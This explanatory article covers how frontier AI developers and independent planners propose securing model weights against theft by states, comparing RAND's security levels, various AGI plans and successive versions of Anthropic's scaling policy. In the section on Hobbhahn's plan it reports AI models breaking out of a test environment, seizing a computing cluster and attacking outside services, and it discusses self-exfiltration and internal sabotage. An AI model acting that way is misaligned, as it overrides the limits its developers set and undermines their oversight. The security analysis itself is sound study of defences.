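# Protecting AI model weights from state theft: what developers' AGI plans promise and what independent plans demand

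## Model weights, the attackers who want them and the five security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model does well on its data, and afterwards they encode nearly all of its abilities. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and let customers send requests to the model without access to the file. Anyone who copies the file no longer needs the company to use the model. Plans for advanced AI differ sharply on whether a developer must be able to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. Several independent proposals make this protection a condition for further development, while the companies' own plans mostly commit to stopping criminals.

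### One file and what it is worth

The weights of a large model can fit on an ordinary external drive. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, according to Our World in Data. The best models of 2024 ran to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND is an American non-profit research organisation, and its report supplies most of the terms used in this debate. The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a few pages of code.

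Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the final training run is only the last stage of the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI.

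A rival needs chips, data and know-how to rebuild the weights from scratch, while a thief needs chips to run the stolen weights and the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the money needed to train GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

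A thief's simplest option is to run the model with nobody watching. A developer that serves a model over the internet can monitor requests and close accounts, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. Refusals trained into the weights are vulnerable too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of know-how, stresses that the gain is immediate, because whoever holds the file can run the model, or train it further for new purposes, without doing any research of their own.

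A government may care more about catching up. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage and worsen race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster because the other is close behind. That estimate looks high for a model already on the market, at least by one measure. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A thief would therefore gain about half a year over freely available models by stealing a released model, and more by stealing an unreleased one. Half a year could still matter a great deal if the model can speed up AI research.

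According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The lack of confirmed public thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

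### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for their 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Twelve were security specialists from government and industry, four were independent experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money available for a single operation. It lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, which it calls attack vectors. RAND listed an attack if it found evidence that somebody had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average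 technology company with commonplace defences. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

The safeguards were based on the scores, then adjusted after further rounds of consultation. A defence against an attack first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company that plans only for criminals can therefore follow its plan without guarding against any of these eight attacks, which leaves it vulnerable to a government.

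The 38 attacks fall into nine categories. Fifteen of them are computer intrusion of a familiar sort, and RAND divides these into running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system altogether. Five more are particular to AI, among them copying a model's abilities by way of its outputs. The remaining 18, nearly half the list, lie largely outside what a software security team watches:

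- physical access to buildings and machines (seven attacks)
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates (five)
- supply chains (three)
- unusual routes to data and networks, including eavesdropping and access to isolated networks (three)

Strength in one category does not make up for a hole in another. Flawless software does nothing about a bribed employee.

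A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. In the Operation Triangulation spying campaign, attackers used four zero-days against the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. States differ from other attackers mostly in how many zero-days they have. An attacker with two may get through one barrier and be stuck at the next, while an attacker with fifty can get through several and also disable the monitoring software. RAND therefore calls for redundancy, with two independent layers of security at the third level of its scale, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

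Insider threat means theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access, such as an engineer who sells a copy of the weights to a competitor. The insider may be acting alone, under bribery or coercion, or as a plant. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about how to reduce it. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

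An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to outside networks, or only a few tightly controlled ones. Isolation makes an attack much harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet malware, which used at least four zero-days, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they were isolated from the internet.

### The five levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes unchanged in 2026, so the figures below are still in use.

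| Level | Attacker it should stop | What one operation can draw on | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; logs of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews |
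| SL3 | Criminal groups and ordinary insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | Access only through software interfaces that make copying hard; sign-off by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights even while chips are using them; routine attempts by the defenders to steal their own weights |
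| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in the three levels below it. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The SL4 attacker also has advantages that a criminal group cannot buy, such as a legal system on its side and access to telephone and internet infrastructure. The dollar figures somewhat understate what states can do. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so another operation costs far less than the same attack would from scratch.

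RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. Protecting against routine state espionage therefore requires SL4. A developer that stops at SL3 is exposed to foreign intelligence services' routine operations as well as their rarest ones.

### What kind of claim a level makes

Saying that a system meets a level is an expert judgement about which attacker would probably fail. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations against it. RAND did not give a failure rate for any level or test the safeguards against a real intelligence service.

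The definitions of SL4 and SL5 refer to stopping "most" operations, but a developer may face more than one attempt, and only one needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten attempts on a system that stops 95 percent of operations would give the attacker about a 40 percent chance of getting the weights. These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something.

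Experts agree less about the security levels meant to stop state attackers. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures likely to reduce a company's productivity and open collaboration. RAND gives reasons to suspect that its estimates understate the threat, since they are based on known attacks and states keep their best methods secret. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was "currently not possible", that the missing technology might take about five years to develop and deploy, and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach that level.

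The labels are also ambiguous. "SL3" can mean an outcome, that criminal groups and insiders would probably fail to steal the weights, or the list of safeguards that RAND's experts thought the minimum for that outcome. RAND calls its lists neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every safeguard and still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy, and another could reach the intended protection by different means. The meaning of a claim also depends on which systems it covers. RAND looked at five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer that has secured its stored weights may have done little to protect the copies its researchers use every day.

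### Developer plans and independent plans

In a developer plan, an AI company sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. An independent plan is a proposal by anyone other than an AI company for reaching transformative AI safely. Transformative AI means AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating AI research. The RAND report, which is neither kind of plan, describes what each security level would require but leaves open which models need which level. The plans disagree on that question.

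According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

The people behind developers' plans and independent plans overlap. Holden Karnofsky, whom RAND thanks for help with its report, wrote about AI risk independently before he joined Anthropic. The four independent experts RAND interviewed had all left frontier developers, and more than half of all its interviewees worked, or had worked, at one. It is therefore very unlikely that developers aim below SL4 because they don't know what states can do.

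## What independent plans ask for, and by when

Most independent plans want model weights to be safe from at least some state operations by the time AI can do the work of AI researchers, rather than by a calendar date. That point may be close. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect fully automated AI research by 2028. IFP also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

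### Protection before AI replaces researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of the demand in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects human-level AI systems to automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The attacker in his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, is China's Ministry of State Security "bringing its full force to bear". In RAND's terms, that is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, so the demand amounts to SL5.

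Aschenbrenner gave developers a few years to secure model weights but wanted know-how protected immediately. The weights that matter most are those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He thought AGI might arrive in 2027. Know-how was more urgent because the companies were already developing the key techniques. According to *Radical Optionality*, he also proposed that the US government eventually bar private companies from working on transformative AI and invest in its own project.

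Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, started from less ambitious assumptions in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He imagined a company that expects AGI by 2027 and will accept no more than three months' delay for safety. He thinks the outcome will be catastrophic by default unless the company meets two minimum conditions. The first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be secretly working against its developers. The weights must also have SL4 protection or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher at a leading company, which his median forecast put in 2027.

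His argument for the security condition is that a company may spend months making a model safe and building systems to monitor it, but a thief who runs the stolen weights has no reason to use any of that. The same goes for a model that copies itself out of the company, which seems more plausible now than it did in January 2025. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. IFP mentions no copying of weights, but a model that can do all this might well be able to attempt it.

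Hobbhahn chose SL4 as the minimum partly because he doubted that anyone could carry out all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years. But an AI that can replace top researchers would probably attract top-priority state operations, which SL4 is not meant to stop. A company that only just met Hobbhahn's condition could still have its weights stolen.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which describes growing calls for the US government to help secure AI research, says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Infiltration doesn't necessarily mean that weights have been stolen, but it matters when choosing a security level, because an agent on the staff has already got past many of the defences that a remote hacker would face.

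The most concrete recent request to the US government comes from IFP. It wants the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and federally funded research centres such as RAND to agree on guidelines for SL4 or SL5 and build a prototype computing cluster at one of these levels, so that a company could move very sensitive weights there "if the situation demands it". IFP sets no date, and its recommendation would not require companies to follow the guidelines or use the cluster. It warns that foreign governments would probably prioritize stealing any American model capable of fully automated AI research, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models.

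### The case for a protected lead

Hobbhahn's argument would hold even if the company had no intention of slowing down. A more common argument is about time:

1. A developer that is ahead can slow down for safety work and still stay ahead, up to the length of its lead.
2. A rival that steals the weights catches up at once, so the developer can no longer slow down without falling behind.
3. Once AI automates AI research, safety work becomes most urgent and a stolen model most useful. Protection therefore has to be in place before then.

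Nick Marsh sorts strategies into Plans A to D in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AI it can still control, and then uses the lead to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Marsh does not like Plan B much because it includes sabotaging Chinese projects, and he thinks China might escalate in response, ending in war. He prefers Plan A, an international agreement to slow down, but considers it the least likely of the four.

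IFP makes a milder version of the same case. It estimates the American lead over China at about eight months and thinks better policy might extend it to more than two years. Companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to alignment, security and commercial uses, but theft of the weights could quickly erase the lead.

Stealing the leader's newest model nearly eliminates its lead in models that day, but the thief still needs chips to run it. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If AI does the research, a thief with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many AI researchers, so the leader should pull ahead again. But if a state steals the newest model every four months, the leader's model is never more than about four months ahead of the best one the state holds.

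How much a month's lead matters depends on the pace of progress. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, an eight-month lead is a twofold advantage in algorithmic efficiency. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, automated research would improve efficiency at least 100,000-fold in one year, or more than 2,000-fold in eight months at a constant growth rate. A tenfold advantage in chips would be small by comparison. Theft would therefore be a setback if progress stays steady, but close to a total loss in Aschenbrenner's scenario. IFP leaves both possibilities open, since full automation might only be enough to sustain the current trend.

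**Is a lead over China what allows a company to slow down?** Only in part, because a company also has competitors at home. The authors of *AI 2027* (2025) imagine the other companies three to nine months behind the leader. Let *F* be the leader's margin over foreign rivals, *D* its margin over the nearest domestic competitor and *C* the delay that tighter security causes, all in months. The time it can spend on safety without losing first place is then roughly

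min(*F*, *D*) − *C*.

If *F* is IFP's eight months, *D* is the low end of the *AI 2027* range, and security takes one month, the company has two months left. If a foreign state steals the weights, *F* drops to about zero and the company has none left, which is the planners' point. But if policy raises *F* from eight months to twenty-four, the company still has only two months, because the domestic competitor is no further behind.

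States can also steal from the leader's competitors. If the leader reaches SL5 while a company three months behind it stays at SL3, a foreign state can steal the second company's model and be three months behind the leader. The argument therefore supports protecting every developer near the frontier, along with some way to stop domestic competitors from overtaking a company that slows down. It gives much weaker support to one company securing only its own weights.

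The delay *C* may be large. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, a January 2025 post, security that stops states would greatly slow all of a company's work, including safety research. If so, a developer that adopts such security to protect its lead could use up much of that lead.

A lead also improves safety only if the developer uses the extra time for safety work. A company that is eight months ahead may prefer to be ten months ahead. Hobbhahn also lists the assumption that leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first very capable AI for safety research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules that would rely less on trust. Development would have to halt at set risk thresholds, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety at checkpoints before continuing. Without rules like these, better security could just let the leading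 company keep racing with less risk of losing its lead to theft.

The claim that protection has to come before automation holds up best, and if anything the planners set the deadline too late. A thief could steal the weights before training finishes, or take a model slightly below the threshold and train it further. Strong security also takes years to prepare, and Hobbhahn warns that a developer will lack some of the measures it needs unless it starts on them well before they seem necessary.

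RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing SL5 technology would take about five years to develop, which points to 2029. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has proposed a national programme to speed up the work. On these timetables, if the company leaders are right about 2028, SL5 will be ready at about the same time as the models that need it, or a little after. If METR's 2032 is closer, SL5 will be ready several years before those models.

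### Deterrence in place of protection

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) disputes that developers should try to stop great powers from stealing model weights, calling this implausible. It asks for security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who would release weights for ideological reasons, which is closest to SL3 among RAND's security levels. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

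Hendrycks and colleagues object to going further mostly because of how it would affect staff. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A company that removed all of them would send its talent abroad, and it would still have to move everyone else to an isolated site. They expect that closing every route for espionage would take years of extreme focus and make the country less competitive in AI.

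*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to restrain great powers. A state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, has reason to fear the outcome whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it. The state can disable the rival's project, at first by covertly sabotaging training runs, then by open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and as a last resort by physical attack. Because each state knows the others can do this, none expects a bid for dominance to succeed, and all hold back. The paper argues that this already describes the situation between AI superpowers.

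On the paper's example escalation ladder, weight theft ranks above ordinary espionage, on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that strong defences can do harm, because a project that nobody can spy on or sabotage looks like an attempt to escape deterrence. They compare this with missile defence in the Cold War, which the two superpowers agreed to limit in 1972 so that both would remain vulnerable. They think a long and well-protected lead, which Plan B depends on, is the thing most likely to provoke an attack.

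Their worst case for theft is the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction, since nobody can take the weights back once they are public. This is a good reason to put terrorists and leakers first, but theft by a state also raises the risk of a public release. It creates another copy of the model, so anyone who wants to leak it can try to get it from the state as well as from the developer.

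The plan also depends on each state noticing in time that the other has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that satellites can find undeclared data centres, but they accept that rivals will need inspections as well as spying. It is harder to know what runs inside a data centre than to find it, and a state with a stolen model can skip the long training run that might have revealed its project. Good inspections would greatly weaken the argument for leaving weights easy to steal, because a rival could check on a project without getting a copy of its model.

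Marsh, who would rather see an agreement with China than a race, lists SL5 data centres among five policies he is unsure about. They would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but they might also hide progress from outsiders and make a secret intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI) more likely. "Bad security is kind of like transparency", he writes. He also worries that security could speed up the race, because developers who expect theft have less reason to push the frontier. This seems less convincing for companies, which can still earn money by selling access to their models even if a foreign intelligence service has a copy.

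### Secret weights and open research

The AI Futures Project has moved from describing theft to planning around it. In its forecast *AI 2027*, which makes no demands, China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2. The fictional American company responds by closing high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres, so that a similar theft would take more than three months. A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), gives weights and algorithmic secrets separate security levels, because a project can guard one well and the other badly.

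AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan works out Marsh's Plan A in detail, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal at its most basic level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

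*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, says the weights themselves will probably need to be safe from nation-states once AI is as capable as top human experts. Its reasons differ from those in the lead argument. A leak would speed up covert projects that break the agreement and make misuse more likely, though the supplement adds that neither would necessarily be fatal.

The main technical safeguard is a limit on outgoing data. Research and training take place in special data centres, and nobody may look directly at the database that holds the weights. All data leaving through the public channel shares a limit of about one megabyte per second. At that rate, stealing a ten-terabyte model, about the size of the next one in *AI 2027*, would take around 116 days, even if the thief had the whole channel. Users bid for the bandwidth, and a public database keeps a copy of everything they take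 out, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside traffic that anyone can inspect.

One weak point is the high-capacity route needed to send new models in bulk to the data centres that serve customers. The other is that American and Chinese auditors work on the research sites, which gives the two governments most able to steal the weights a legitimate presence near them.

The plan gives up on keeping algorithms secret. It calls SL5 protection for know-how "incredibly difficult", because people can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it. It guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if research were public, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and 14 percent even if they could neither leave nor communicate. The plan cautions that these numbers are very rough and do not come from security experts.

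Aschenbrenner wanted know-how locked up at once and weights a few years later, while the AI Futures Project would publish nearly all the know-how and guard the weights. Both positions make sense given how each expects the world to slow down. A country that depends on its lead needs to keep its algorithms secret. Under a treaty, the AI Futures Project sees others catching up as a benefit, because companies have less reason to race for a better algorithm if competitors will see it immediately. But this plan depends on the treaty. If the treaty never comes about, a developer that followed the plan would have published its know-how and would have only its protected weights and any advantage in chips.

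### Who would have to act

The plans say little about money. Hobbhahn assumes that the US government and military protect the leading project and that no major new legislation passes, so it is unclear who would authorise the spending. IFP comes closest to an answer for its prototype, which government bodies would build with hardware donated by AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers.

There are good reasons why these plans so often involve the government. A company that pays for SL5 on its own falls behind competitors that do not. It would also have trouble finding out whether its security worked. Commercial testers can try to break into a network, but they cannot lawfully do everything an intelligence service would, such as compromising suppliers or threatening staff.

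The table uses RAND's levels, and "about" marks a translation from plans that describe the attacker in other words.

| Plan | Level or attacker | Deadline | Who acts and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Chinese state security at full strength (about SL5) | Weights before AGI, perhaps 2027; know-how at once | US government, through a project of its own |
| Hobbhahn | SL4 or higher | When AI can replace a top researcher; median forecast 2027 | Developers, with government protection assumed; payer not named |
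| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders (about SL3) | No date; most urgent for models that could help build weapons of mass destruction | Companies, with government help on vetting and intelligence; payer not named |
| Marsh | SL5 data centres, as a policy he is unsure about | No date; the post covers the next two or three years | US government; payer not named |
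| AI Futures Project | Nation-states, for weights only (about SL4 to SL5) | When AI matches top human experts | Companies run the data centres, American and Chinese governments monitor them; payer not named |
| IFP | SL4 or SL5 | No date; most urgent for models that can fully automate AI research | US government agencies, with donated hardware from industry |

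## What Anthropic's plans promise on state-level theft

From March 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a condition much like Hobbhahn's, requiring protection against theft by states once AI greatly accelerated AI research. The company then turned that requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. In November 2026, it announced that it had met its current threshold for AI-accelerated research.

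### Versions 1 and 2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally required the company to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recalls in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Every version up to 2.2 kept that commitment.

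Version 1 set out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. At ASL-3, non-state attackers should be unlikely to get the weights, and states should be unable to get them without significant expense. Version 1 left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the higher safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time those safeguards became necessary.

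Version 2.0 followed in October 2024 and put less weight on lists of controls and more on results. It also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation (training another model on their outputs). Anthropic's reason was that those models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

A clear requirement on states came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from March 2025. It tied security to four capability thresholds:

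| What the model can do | Security required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | ASL-4 at minimum, possibly higher |

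Anthropic described ASL-4 security only as protection against theft of the weights by "state-level adversaries". It never published a list of the safeguards this would require.

The last threshold was more precise. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold and improvements made after training a further 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year, or 35² over two years, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold. ASL-4 security became the minimum if Anthropic observed or projected that much progress in a single year.

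Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also specified what the company would do if ASL-3 security was late. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. The policy had no equivalent procedure for ASL-4, although Anthropic's general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards still applied.

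A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that total was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The board could also amend the policy at any time, as it later did.

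In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal essay on what a company in Anthropic's position would have to get right for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman expected the first transformative models to need ASL-4. Combined with version 2.1 of the policy, this puts protection against states at about the point where most independent plans call for it. But the essay is one employee's view of what success would take, and Anthropic does not have to explain itself if it does something else. The policy, by contrast, was a public commitment by the company, with a board, a responsible officer and a procedure for reporting breaches.

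### Which insiders count

Anthropic changed the scope of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic promised strong protection against "most attackers", including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The standard also covered states that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The company expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers could do.

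In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to deal with most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state and every sophisticated insider. It defines insiders as "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. ASL-3 therefore still covered a receptionist who tried to get at the weights, but no longer covered an engineer who works with them.

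Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it seems larger when measured on RAND's scale. SL3 should stop an insider who has few resources but real access, and since May 2025 Anthropic has promised less than that under ASL-3. Equating its commitment with SL3 therefore somewhat overstates it.

Anthropic gave two reasons in its changelog. First, at ASL-3, the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards) is more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. Second, at the lower of the two research thresholds, the company was mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging its developer from within, which doesn't require theft.

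The first reason works if the thief keeps the model private. But if an insider publishes the weights, many people get an unguarded model at once, and no patch can undo the release. Limiting access to a few employees is not very reassuring either, since a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them.

Anthropic's promise leaves out these insiders, but its non-binding plans of October 2024 included ending standing access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. These measures would make theft harder for an engineer too, though the company no longer claimed that they would be enough.

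### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the if-then rules with a table. One column lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. Another lists measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protection at about RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry column. Anthropic recommends it for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, and for models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

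Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic thought such evidence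 made a weak case for action by other companies and governments, particularly in a political climate hostile to regulation.

Anthropic also argued that the higher requirements might be impossible to meet alone, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". But the new table recommends SL4, so a judgement about SL5 gives that argument little support. Nine months earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had written that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning.

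Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because with a looser definition it could have announced that it met its own standard, and few outsiders would have noticed the difference. Instead, anyone can compare the two columns and see how far apart they are.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle, though he expects the policy, the roadmap and the risk reports to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

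**Did Anthropic break a promise?** The old policy stated that the company might lower its requirements and that the board could change the text, so nobody had an unconditional guarantee. But the footnote allowed lower requirements only if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that one had. It removed the requirement in advance, for a situation it expected. Someone who joined or supported the company because of the pause commitment has good grounds to complain, even if the company's reasons turn out to be sound. The industry column now records what Anthropic thinks ought to happen, which gives it roughly the same standing as Bowman's essay.

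The rewrite kept one part of the old footnote. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish an analysis of those competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

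### What Anthropic owes at the research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. Its security measures for automated research are the same as in version 3.0, but Anthropic has twice rewritten the threshold that triggers them.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. The company meets the threshold if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also meets the threshold if AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so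 a ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold.

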